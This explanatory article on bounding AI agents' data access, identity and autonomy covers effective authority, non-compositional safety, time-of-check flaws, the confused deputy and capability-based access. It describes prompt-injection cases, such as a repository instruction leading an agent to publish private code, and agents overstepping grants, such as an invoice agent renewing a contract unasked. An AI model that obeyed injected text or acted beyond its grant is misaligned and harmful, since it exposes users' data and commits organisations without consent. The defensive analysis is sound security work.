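# Keeping an AI agent's combined data access, identity and autonomy within what was granted

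## What an agent may see, whom it acts for, and what it may do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Someone asks it to fix a bug, process a batch of invoices or write up a quarter's records, and the agent works out the steps. Organisations that use agents restrict which data an agent may read, settle whose permissions it uses, and decide which actions need a person's consent. Usually different people set these limits in different systems. A database administrator might control the records, while an identity team issues the accounts and the agent's developers decide when it must ask for consent.

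An agent can keep to all of those limits and still produce a result that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice agent that notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. With no attacker involved, the agent plausibly infers that renewing the subscription would let invoice processing continue, so it attempts the payment. The payment rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, but a renewal is a new contract with legal consequences, and the organisation had only asked the agent to process invoices.

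### How an agent acts

The language model inside an agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot touch a database or a mailbox itself. A software layer called the harness connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine on which they run. The harness sends the model the user's goal and a description of each available tool and its arguments. The model replies with a proposed call, such as a search of the records database for the third quarter. The harness, or a tool server behind it, executes the call, typically by presenting a credential, which is a token, key or account that a service accepts as proof of permission. The harness then adds the result to the context, the accumulated text that the model reads before its next decision, and calls the model again. A session is one run of this loop, from its start until the harness discards the context.

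In conventional software, a programmer fixes the sequence of calls in advance. An agent's sequence depends on the results it receives as it runs, so whoever sets its limits has to do so before knowing what it will try to do.

Every action in the loop passes through software other than the model, which makes that software a natural place for a check. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that can stop an action before it takes effect, such as a gateway that blocks mail to unknown addresses. An instruction telling the model never to write to outsiders is not an enforcement point, because the model may not follow it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, accordingly recommends access controls that make a forbidden tool impossible to call over prompts that tell the agent not to use it.

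The same loop also makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, their best-known weakness. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. It can work because the context holds both the user's request and everything the tools have returned as text, and the model may act on any of it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe such text as "data attempting to act as authority". They argue that the system that authorises actions should provide the remedy, because making models harder to fool has not solved the problem.

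Injection is only one of the ways an agent goes wrong. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, included excessive agency in a list of risks. Its entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, defines this as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions regardless of what made the model malfunction, and names hallucination and poor performance among the triggers. A limit that holds only against attackers would not have prevented the subscription renewal. OWASP (2026) has since replaced that list with an edition that draws on thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection is still first and excessive agency is now third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

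### The report assistant

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to write a report from a set of approved records, get it reviewed and send it to one particular person. The assistant fetches the records, drafts a summary and hands it to a second agent for review, then sends the summary to Alice, a contact at a partner organisation. It can analyse the records locally or use a hosted service, which would mean sending them to another company.

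A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service that can hold authority and be held to it. In this example, the user, the assistant, the reviewing agent and the hosted service are all principals. A permission is one allowed operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading the third-quarter records. An effect is a consequence in the world, such as Alice now having *S*. As Wei and Xiong put it, "a permission names an interface; an effect names a consequence." The difference matters a good deal because a single permission to send mail covers sending *S* to Alice, sending *S* to a competitor, and sending the entire archive to either of them.

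A grant is the authority a principal gives an agent for a task, with its conditions. In Wei and Xiong's formal version it records who issued it, to which agent and for what task, and then lists:

- the effects it permits, here reading the approved records and disclosing *S* to Alice;
- obligations that must hold before release, such as a completed review;
- constraints on which sources may settle a choice the grant left open;
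- conditions of validity, such as an expiry date or a budget.

An approval is narrower. It is an explicit human confirmation of a particular action, or of a widening of the grant.

The third item on that list is easy to overlook. Suppose the grant refers to "the partner contact" and a directory the organisation trusts lists that person as Alice. The directory entry fills in a detail the user left open. If a retrieved document also contains a request to copy Bob, that request would change the grant by adding a recipient, and a retrieved document has no authority to do that. Yet the directory entry and the request arrive in the same context, as the same kind of text.

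### The three boundaries

The data boundary limits which data an agent may read and, if specified, where those data may go. Two copies of the report assistant could act for the same user under the same approval rules and differ only in their data boundaries, with one allowed to read only the approved records and the other also allowed to read the correspondence behind them. The boundaries could also differ only in the recipients they allow, if both copies may read the same records but only one may pass them to the hosted service.

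The identity boundary is the limit set by whom the agent acts for and whose permissions it uses. Parkinson and colleagues describe two ways an agent can get authority. Either the user delegates it, so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or the organisation issues it to an identity that belongs to the agent. Suppose one copy of the assistant uses the user's delegated authority, another uses its own identity, and both can open the same records. The two would normally look the same. If the user then moves to another department and loses access to the records, the first copy should lose access too, but the second can still read them. The second copy might also summarise the records for a colleague who has no right to see them. This is known as the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for somebody who lacks it.

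The autonomy boundary limits which actions an agent may carry out without a new human decision. Two copies with the same data and identity can still differ in autonomy if one sends *S* as soon as the reviewing agent passes it and the other waits for the user to confirm. IMDA's illustration of software engineering agents includes a similar pair. Neither agent can write to files or reach outside systems, but one needs approval to open any file in a directory it can list, while the other can search and read files freely.

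IMDA uses the word "autonomy" more broadly than this, to cover how much freedom an agent's instructions leave it as well as how closely people supervise it. By this definition, an agent that follows a detailed written procedure is less autonomous even if nobody approves its steps. The definition is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it is less useful for judging what the agent could do if something goes wrong, because a procedure written into a prompt does not prevent the agent from departing from it.

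These boundaries are distinct, but changing one can change another. Changing the account an agent uses nearly always changes what it can read, which is why the two copies with different identities had to start with matching access. One boundary also cannot replace another. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the records, and the approval does not prevent it from disclosing them by another permitted path.

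Zhou and Zhang mark four points in the report workflow that each need an authorisation decision of their own. All three boundaries bear on each of them:

| Step | Data | Identity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records | Are these the approved records? | Whose right to read them is the assistant using? | May it open others that turn out to be relevant? |
| Use the hosted service | May the records go to the company that runs it? | Whose account does the assistant use there? | May it choose this route without asking? |
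| Delegate the review | May the reviewing agent see the draft? | What authority passes to the reviewing agent? | May the assistant bring in another agent unasked? |
| Send *S* to Alice | Is this text *S*, and is this address Alice's? | In whose name does the message go out? | Who has to confirm it first? |

Permission in one row does not imply permission in the next. For example, the right to open a document need not include the right to transmit it. The assistant may never need the permission in the second row, because it can do the analysis locally. The access a task needs therefore depends on the plan the agent picks. The hosted plan may need every permission it uses, even though a different plan would have finished the same report with less disclosure.

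### Three meanings of "granted"

When people say that an agent stayed within what it was granted, they may mean within what the credential technically allows, within what the user is entitled to do, or within what the user meant to permit for this task.

In one of OWASP's examples, a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects to the document store with a privileged account that can open every user's files. Suppose an employee asks an agent with this tool to summarise the minutes of one project. The credential lets the agent read everyone's files, but the employee is entitled to read only her own, which include her payslips and notes on unrelated work, and she meant the agent to use only the minutes. If the agent opens a colleague's file, the credential permits it but the employee's entitlement doesn't. If it opens her payslip and includes her salary in the summary, it stays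 within both, but she never agreed to that. The document store would record a valid request in both cases.

The first two meanings often coincide, which makes the excess harder to see. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site, through an older type of access token with the broad "repo" scope. (A scope is the range of operations, resources or data that a credential or delegation covers.) The token gives the agent roughly 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can write. An auditor who compared the agent's access with the user's own would find little to object to. Yet the agent needs only two read-only tools on one repository to summarise that repository's open issues. A narrower token would have prevented the attack that published private code, but it would also have failed on the user's next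 request, to fix a broken build, which requires writing. The token's scope is fixed when it is issued, even though what the user means to permit changes from task to task.

The three do not always nest, either. A manager might intend an agent to fetch a file that she has no right to see. IMDA's rule of thumb is that a user should not be able to give an agent more permissions than the user has. Zhou and Zhang build the same rule into their definition, in which a grant delegates part of the user's authority within bounds set by organisational policy. Under that definition, the manager's intention does not create a grant.

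The user's intent is the hardest of the three to determine. Users usually state a goal and leave the operations to the agent, so they never write down much of what they would allow or refuse. The grant is someone's attempt to write it down, and it can be wrong before the agent does anything. In the invoice case, limits on vendor and amount approximated "pay our bills" reasonably well but did not distinguish paying a bill from signing a contract.

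### Effective authority

Effective authority, unlike the meanings above, covers everything an agent could cause to happen if it tried, directly or through the credentials, tools and other agents it can reach. Parkinson and colleagues define it in a form suited to calculation, as the set of operation–resource pairs that an agent can cause the deployment to perform at a given time. If *E* is the agent's effective authority and *G* is what the grant permits, both written as sets of effects, the excess is everything in *E* that is not in *G*.

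Effective authority is close to what the credential allows, but not identical. If the document tool accepted only paths inside the current user's folder, and the agent had no other way to use the privileged account, colleagues' files would be outside *E* even though the credential still covered them. A second credential, or another agent that will act on request, enlarges *E* without changing the first credential. Approval rules reduce what the agent can do alone only where an enforcement point holds the action until a person answers. OpenAI's guide proposes a related measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

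*E* is hard to work out for a real deployment because a tool may do more than its name suggests. Effect contracts are meant to address this by stating explicitly what a tool call can read, send and change.

The excess is probably large in most organisations. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. These figures describe the environment agents are moving into, but are weak evidence of how anyone configures agents. Such excess persists because the people and programs that hold it mostly never use it. Agents may be more likely to use it. In a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios, cited in the same paper, six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a weaker one would have been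 enough.

### Other ways to divide the subject

The division into data, identity and autonomy is a convention among practitioners, and other sources divide the subject differently. IMDA comes close, giving separate advice on access to tools and data, on autonomy and on agent identity. OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and shows the difference with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. A malicious message makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer could have prevented this by using a tool with no send function, using a read-only credential, or requiring the user to press "send". OWASP has no separate heading for identity and treats the shared privileged account as a type of excessive permission. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists six security dimensions, including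 identity context and the protection of data, memory and state. Its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts whole systems into four classes by their agency and the human oversight they receive. Wei and Xiong use five "control planes".

Researchers tend to classify work in this area by mechanism. Zhou and Zhang group the work of 2024 to 2026 into four families, which map only roughly onto the boundaries. Identity and delegation maps easily onto the identity boundary, since its mechanisms establish who is acting for whom and how much authority passes between them. The data boundary draws on two families. Action and resource enforcement checks operations at the point where tools run, and can refuse a read. Information-flow control restricts where data may go once the agent has them, often using labels that travel with the data.

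The remaining family, policy specification and derivation, turns task requirements and user choices into rules that software can enforce. It supports all three boundaries but matters most for autonomy, which has no family of its own. Some policy systems let users record reusable decisions to allow an action, refuse it or ask first, and these decisions set the autonomy boundary. Action enforcement is what holds an action until the user answers. A team could therefore have good mechanisms for identity and information flow but nothing that makes the agent wait for a person.

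## Why separately correct limits can allow too much together

An agent can cause an effect that its data, identity or autonomy limits forbid, even if every action must pass the checks for all three. This can happen although each added check should either narrow what the agent can do or make no difference.

For a single request, adding a limit cannot allow more. Let *D*, *I* and *A* be the sets of requests that the data, identity and autonomy limits permit. A request that must satisfy all three limits must be in *D* ∩ *I* ∩ *A*, the set of requests common to all three, which cannot be larger than *D*, *I* or *A*. A fourth limit can remove requests from that set but cannot add any. If the data limit lets only the summary *S* go to Alice, no choice of account or approval rule will let the underlying records go to her as well.

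This argument depends on three assumptions: every check evaluates the whole request in the same terms, its result is still valid when the action takes effect, and any harm comes from a single request. Agents often break these assumptions, even when the agents aren't under attack.

### Checks on different requests

In the report workflow, say the assistant prepares *S* correctly but attaches the third-quarter records to its message to Alice by mistake.

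| Limit | What the check receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A request to read the third-quarter records | Pass: the user approved these records |
| Identity | A token for the user's mail account | Pass: the token is valid |
| Autonomy | A request to use the "send mail" tool | Pass: the reviewing agent has cleared the draft |

All three answers are correct. The data limit forbids sending the records to Alice, but only the database enforces it, and the outgoing message goes through the mail service, which checks only the token. Here *D* contains reads, *I* contains tokens and *A* contains tool names, so their intersection doesn't determine who gets the records. Wei and Xiong say this kind of loss occurs between components that each verify something other than the original restriction. Adding another check may not help. For example, a virus scan on outgoing mail would narrow what the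 assistant can send, but the records would still reach Alice.

### Checks at different times

A correct answer can also go out of date before the action happens. Suppose the assistant attaches the right file this time, but the message waits in a queue.

| Time | Event | May *S* go to Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The user confirms the message | Yes |
| 09:05 | The mail server is busy, so the message joins a queue | Yes |
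| 09:20 | Alice moves to a competitor, and the directory drops her as the partner contact | No |
| 09:30 | The queue releases the message without a new check | No, but it goes |

Zhou and Zhang list other versions of the problem. A delegated agent may keep working after its parent changes the plan, a cached result may remain available after access to its source is lost, and a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

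Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for opportunities for it in 66 ordinary agent tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. In 56 of the tasks, they found an early call that reads something a later call assumes has not changed. These are only opportunities for the flaw, since nothing need actually change between the two calls.

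The remedies had mixed results. An automatic detector that worked from tool descriptions caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Merging the check and the action into one tool worked better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging environment. With all the countermeasures running, the share of runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, but a better model would still have the gap because it comes from making separate tool calls. Merging tools also can't help with a message that waits in a queue for half an hour, so the queue would have to repeat the check when it releases the message.

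There is little other work on this. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts two papers on the topic. The other paper found that the flaw was common across ten open-source browser agents.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an analysis of tokens that remain valid until they expire, even if someone has withdrawn the permission behind them. The number of unauthorised operations grows with both the agent's speed and the token's remaining life. At ten operations a second, a token with five minutes left allows up to 3,000 unauthorised operations.

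### Sequences of permitted actions

Even complete and timely checks can miss a harm that no single action causes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to read a confidential document and to send an external message, and does one after the other. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two in total.

The problem is easiest to see with numerical limits. Suppose a user lets a scheduling assistant tell an outsider about at most three free slots, and a guard checks each message against that limit.

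| Message | Slots disclosed | Check on this message | Running total | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Pass | 2 | Pass |
| 2 | 1 | Pass | 3 | Pass |
| 3 | 2 | Pass | 5 | Refuse |

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested agents on a calendar task with a limit on cumulative disclosure. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no measurable difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure eliminated the violations and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends a good deal on the model.

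A running total works here because disclosures of this kind add up. Combinations of data are harder to guard against. Tallam notes that two datasets a user is allowed to read separately can together reveal something the user has no right to know, even without an attacker. For example, a table of pay by job title becomes a list of personal salaries once an agent joins it to a staff directory in which most titles are unique. A guard would have to work out what the join reveals, which it can't do by counting the records read.

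Pandey and colleagues also describe a violation that shows up only when runs are compared. Their scheduling assistant is allowed to share when its user is busy but not why. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so each run looks fine alone. But the user's availability was identical in both runs, so unless the choice was random, the reason the user was busy must have affected it.

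These runs break the rule that two runs with the same task and the same authorised view must disclose the same thing. A single run cannot break this rule because it always matches itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore pass every run and miss every violation, however capable it is. The experiments fit the proof. Eight of nine language models approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth objected in three, about as rarely as it did to harmless runs. When shown both runs, eight models flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17.

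The proof shows that a blind spot exists but doesn't show that agents exploit it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such dependence in 80 trials, which puts its rate on that task below about 4%. A designer can also prevent the leak without a monitor by generating each offer from the free/busy view alone.

### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) generalizes the case of reading a document and then mailing it into a theorem. It models capabilities, such as querying a database or sending mail, as nodes in a directed hypergraph. The nodes are connected by rules, each with a set of preconditions and a set of results, and a rule applies only when all of its preconditions are present. In an ordinary graph, each arrow has only one precondition.

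The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the set eventually makes available. To compute it, one applies every rule whose preconditions are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera illustrates this with a travel agent that can at first only parse a request and look up a customer's profile. Parsing unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. Price comparison requires both searches and the profile, so it becomes available a round later. After five rounds the agent has all 12 capabilities in the example, including a bundled offer that requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance. The computation is fast: with *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* preconditions per rule, it takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*.

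A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Spera proves that joining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one, and the proof needs only three nodes and one rule. For the report assistant, *u*₁ is reading confidential records, *u*₂ is sending mail to outsiders, and the forbidden capability *f* is disclosing the records to an outsider. The rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*.

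| Starting set | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*u*₁} | No, *u*₂ is missing | {*u*₁} | Yes |
| {*u*₂} | No, *u*₁ is missing | {*u*₂} | Yes |
| {*u*₁, *u*₂} | Yes | {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*} | No |

Spera adds that two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one only if there is a rule that requires more than one capability at once. If every rule required just one, anything reachable from the combined set would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. If the result were unsafe, the original set containing that starting capability would already have been unsafe.

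Taking capabilities away never makes a safe set unsafe, so every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that removing any one capability makes safe. In the table, {*u*₁, *u*₂} is minimal. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, so an administrator with a complete list of minimal unsafe sets could check any new group against that list.

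Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast algorithm for it is known. That cannot be right unless every coNP-complete problem has a fast algorithm (that is, unless P = NP), because the paper's own definition lets one check a set by computing its closure and then the closure with each member removed in turn. A set of ten capabilities therefore takes eleven fast computations. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be slow, however. If a forbidden outcome requires ten steps, and either of two interchangeable tools can perform each step, there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. An administrator checking whether one particular deployment is safe doesn't need the list, because a single closure computation on the pooled capabilities gives the answer.

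The paper also has a theorem that extra capabilities bring diminishing returns, but it fails on the three-node example, where *u*₂ adds one item to the closure on its own and two once *u*₁ is present. The main result depends on neither of these claims.

Spera found joint preconditions in 383 of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, or 42.6% (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. For ToolBench, an automated rule identified the dependencies and two annotators checked a tenth of the sample, while TaskBench supplies its own labels. Results from two further benchmarks were still pending.

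These figures count tasks in which some step requires several others, as a travel itinerary requires both bookings, whether or not the outcome is forbidden. The condition the theorem relies on is evidently common in agents' work, but all 383 cases could be harmless.

### Older results

Computer scientists have studied how permissions combine since the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. Commands can add or remove rights, users, programs or objects, but only if certain rights are already in the table. The paper's safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. For an agent, the equivalent question is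 what authority it could come to hold, which may be more than it holds now.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a given right can leak. They showed how to build a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Users stand for the cells of the machine's tape, and rights record the symbols written there. A chosen right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for all machines. Particular systems can still be provably safe. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can decide whether a right can leak, though it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected errors in two lesser results of the original paper, but the main theorem stands.

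This 1976 model already included joint preconditions, since a command can test for several rights at once. Spera's version is much easier to analyse because its capabilities form a fixed list and are never lost once acquired. That suits a fixed catalogue of tools, but it works less well for an agent that can create accounts, issue tokens or start other agents. The 1976 theorem is the more relevant warning for such an agent.

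In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian (1993) asked what happens when organisations link systems that are each secure, and set out two principles. The principle of autonomy requires that any access a system permits internally remain possible after the link. (Autonomy here means the independence of each system's administrators, not how freely an agent acts.) The principle of security requires that any access a system denies internally remain impossible, even by an indirect route.

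In one example, a corporation has just bought a research organisation. Alice supervises a project at the research organisation and can read Bob's files, but he can't read hers. At the corporation, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and can read his files. It seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. But if Bob is also allowed to read Diana's files, he can reach Alice's papers through Diana and Charles, which breaks the principle of security. Neither new permission would break it alone.

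Every arrow in this example has a single precondition, so Spera's claim that the failure cannot arise in an ordinary graph needs a qualification. The claim holds when someone pools capabilities under fixed rules, but not when two administrators each add a link, because a route needs all of its links, which is also a joint precondition. Teams add links in this way when they connect an agent to new services one at a time.

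Gong and Qian showed that it is easy to detect a violation by working out everything that everyone can reach and comparing it with what each system permitted before. The time this takes grows at most with the cube of the number of users. Repair is harder because choosing the largest set of new links that is still secure is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An administrator can quickly reach a secure arrangement by adding links one by one and skipping any that causes a violation, but an early link may rule out two others that would have been more useful. The journal version, *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1996), adds that the problem is undecidable in a general setting.

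Whether the whole is secure also depends on how the systems are connected. In a star, where every system connects only to a central one, the whole is secure if each connection is secure. The same is true of any tree, but a ring can be insecure even when each connection is secure. An agent that sits between several services looks like the centre of a star, but the guarantee is limited because the principle of security protects only accesses within each system. When an agent copies records from one system to a recipient in another, it creates a new access between systems, which Gong and Qian allow unless somebody has explicitly forbidden it.

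### How much the theorem adds

Spera reports knowing of no earlier formal proof that safety is non-compositional when capabilities have joint preconditions. Mathematically, though, the result mostly restates known facts. Spera concedes that the same failure was familiar in logic programming and the theory of concurrent systems, and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. Pandey and colleagues trace the general fact that security properties need not compose back to McCullough's work in 1988. Spera cites neither the 1976 paper nor Gong and Qian, whose merger is already a formal case of secure parts making an insecure whole. The new paper's contribution is mainly practical. A team that has been approving tools one at a time can quickly test any combination of them, given a catalogue of the tools with written preconditions.

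A more serious objection, which is partly right, is that this works only for dangers somebody has listed in advance. The closure can reveal an unexpected route to an outcome already marked as forbidden, which is useful in a system with hundreds of tools. But it can't flag an outcome nobody marked, or follow a route through a rule nobody wrote down. If a mail tool also copies attachments to a public folder and the catalogue omits this, the closure will classify an unsafe combination as safe. Spera suggests learning the rules from logs in future work, but logs contain only combinations that have already occurred. Short lists of forbidden combinations, such as the Agents Rule of Two, also depend on somebody choosing the right combinations.

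A team doesn't have to list the bad outcomes if it treats every effect outside the grant as forbidden. In the invoice case, nobody had thought to forbid signing a new contract, but this rule would have forbidden it because the grant covered only processing invoices. However, the agent will sometimes have to stop before a harmless action that the grant left out.

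## Whose permissions apply when an agent acts for someone

When an agent asks a service to open a folder, the service applies the permissions attached to the agent's credential, even if the user it acts for has far fewer. The choice of credential therefore determines much of what the agent can do, as well as whose name appears in the service's log.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the user's own credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, calls this impersonation. A service cannot distinguish the agent from the user within the rights the credential covers. If either deletes a file, the log names the user. An issuer can limit the damage by restricting the credential to certain operations or to a few minutes, but the log still won't show which of them acted. *Delegated Authority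 Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), a draft for an industry body, adds that withdrawing a shared credential from one holder also locks out the other.

An organisation can instead give the agent its own account, which Microsoft calls app-only access. The agent's actions are then easy to pick out in the log, but the log doesn't show whom the agent was serving, which matters because one agent may work for many people at once (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). Any of them may be able to use the agent to get material they could not open themselves.

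The third arrangement uses the credentials of whoever built the agent. It is common in products that let office staff build agents without programming, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The builder, or "maker", can connect an agent to another service by signing in with a personal account, and the agent then uses that account for everyone who talks to it. Microsoft warns in its documentation that a user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits, but it leaves the option on by default. The connected service receives the maker's credential, so its log would normally name the maker rather than the person using the agent. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) lists a check, still in development in July, to stop people from sharing agents that rely on such credentials.

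Finally, the agent can present a delegation that names both the user and the agent. The service can then check both sets of permissions and log both names, but it may only log the names. If it still applies the user's full permissions, the log is better than under impersonation but the exposure is the same.

In all four arrangements, an attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection can use whatever the agent can reach. The arrangements differ in how much the agent can reach and in which ordinary users also gain access.

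| Credential | What an attacker could use | Users who gain access they lacked | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | Everything the credential covers | None | The user |
| The agent's account | Everything the account can reach | Anyone with fewer rights than the account | The agent |
| The maker's | Everything the credential covers | Anyone with fewer rights than the maker | The maker |
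| A delegation naming user and agent | Only what both may reach, if the service checks both | None, if the service checks both | The user and the agent |

A log with both names must still make it possible to identify a responsible person. Bucci and colleagues argue that an agent that exists for a few seconds can never be the responsible party, so an investigator has to find whoever gave it the task. Ordinary logs often lack that information even when only people are involved. If Bob asks Alice to let Carol read one of Alice's files, the log records that Alice changed the file's permissions but not that Bob asked her to.

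### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

An agent with its own account can fail the way a compiler did in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

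The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy found no faulty line of code to blame. The part that wrote the debugging output had been correct when somebody wrote it, and it became wrong only later, when the staff added the permission for the statistics file. The obvious repairs were also unsatisfactory:

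- The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory.
- It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user's authority was for writing the debugging output and the staff's was for writing the statistics, but the compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between them. A request to open the billing file would have failed with the user's authority selected. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files. By then the rule for whether a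 program could open a file already contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Suppose the report assistant's account can open the finance department's folders because the assistant needs a template stored there. An employee from another department asks it to summarise a folder called "Planned redundancies". The assistant passes the name to its document tool, and the document store checks the assistant's account and opens the folder. As at Tymshare, the program used its own permissions to carry out someone else's request.

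An agent is also more exposed than the compiler was, because the compiler took the name of its output file only from the user's command, while an agent can take a name from anything in its context, including an email from a stranger. Tymshare's switching command would help only if software outside the model chose the authority, because a model that misjudges whose request it is carrying out would probably also choose the wrong authority.

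### Access lists and capabilities

Tymshare's operating system used access lists, which record who may do what with each resource. When a program named a file, the system looked up whether that program could use it. The system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, which it did.

Hardy's alternative is a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. Lecture notes from UT Austin give the example of a file descriptor, the handle an operating system gives a program for an open file. The program can pass the handle to another program, which can then use the file without needing its own permission.

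| Event | With access lists | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses where the output goes | The user sends a file name | The user sends a capability for a file |
| The user tries to choose the billing file | Anyone can type its name | The user has no capability for it to send |
| The compiler writes the debugging output | The system checks the compiler's permissions | The compiler uses the user's capability |
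| The compiler writes its statistics | The system checks the compiler's permissions | The compiler uses its own capability for that file |

In the report workflow, the user would select the third-quarter records in a file picker, and the document tool would accept only handles from the picker. If a retrieved document mentioned the payroll folder, the agent still could not use the tool to open that folder, because it would have only the folder's name and not a handle.

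This works less well when nobody can predict which files a task will need, which is common with agents. The user might then hand over a capability for a whole archive, and the agent would have to name a file within it. Bucci and colleagues point out that this again separates the choice of resource from the permission, which caused the original problem. They propose that the recipient first derive a capability for the single resource and then use that. For an agent, the harness would have to do this, since an injected instruction could otherwise influence which file the model picked.

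A capability can also leak if it is a string that the model can read, because someone may be able to persuade the model to reveal it. Bucci and colleagues doubt that language-model agents can keep secrets at all. The harness can hold the string and show the model only a label such as "file 3". The model then can't reveal the string, but an agent that also has access to "file 7" can still pick the wrong file.

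Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system relied on capabilities, so he was not a neutral judge. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists and performed very well, but he gives no figures. His argument about the compiler holds regardless. He also warns that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. This is a more awkward point for anyone deploying agents now, because an organisation whose document stores and databases all use access lists cannot easily start again.

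### The intersection rule

The usual answer for such organisations keeps the access lists but consults two of them:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what organisational policy allows

Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* already describes a version of this for ordinary applications that act for a signed-in user. An application can never have more privileges than that user, whose own privileges depend on policy or administrator roles. In an example from Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an application has permission to update every employee's profile, but this does not let everyone who runs the application edit everyone else's profile.

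Suppose a user can open 200 folders and an agent's account can open 40. Both can open 12 of the same folders, and the task requires two of those 12. Company policy bars agents from three of the 12, none of which the task requires.

| Permissions in force | Folders within reach | Closed to the user | Not needed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's alone | 200 | 0 | 198 |
| The agent's alone | 40 | 28 | 38 |
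| User ∩ agent | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| User ∩ agent ∩ policy | 9 | 0 | 7 |
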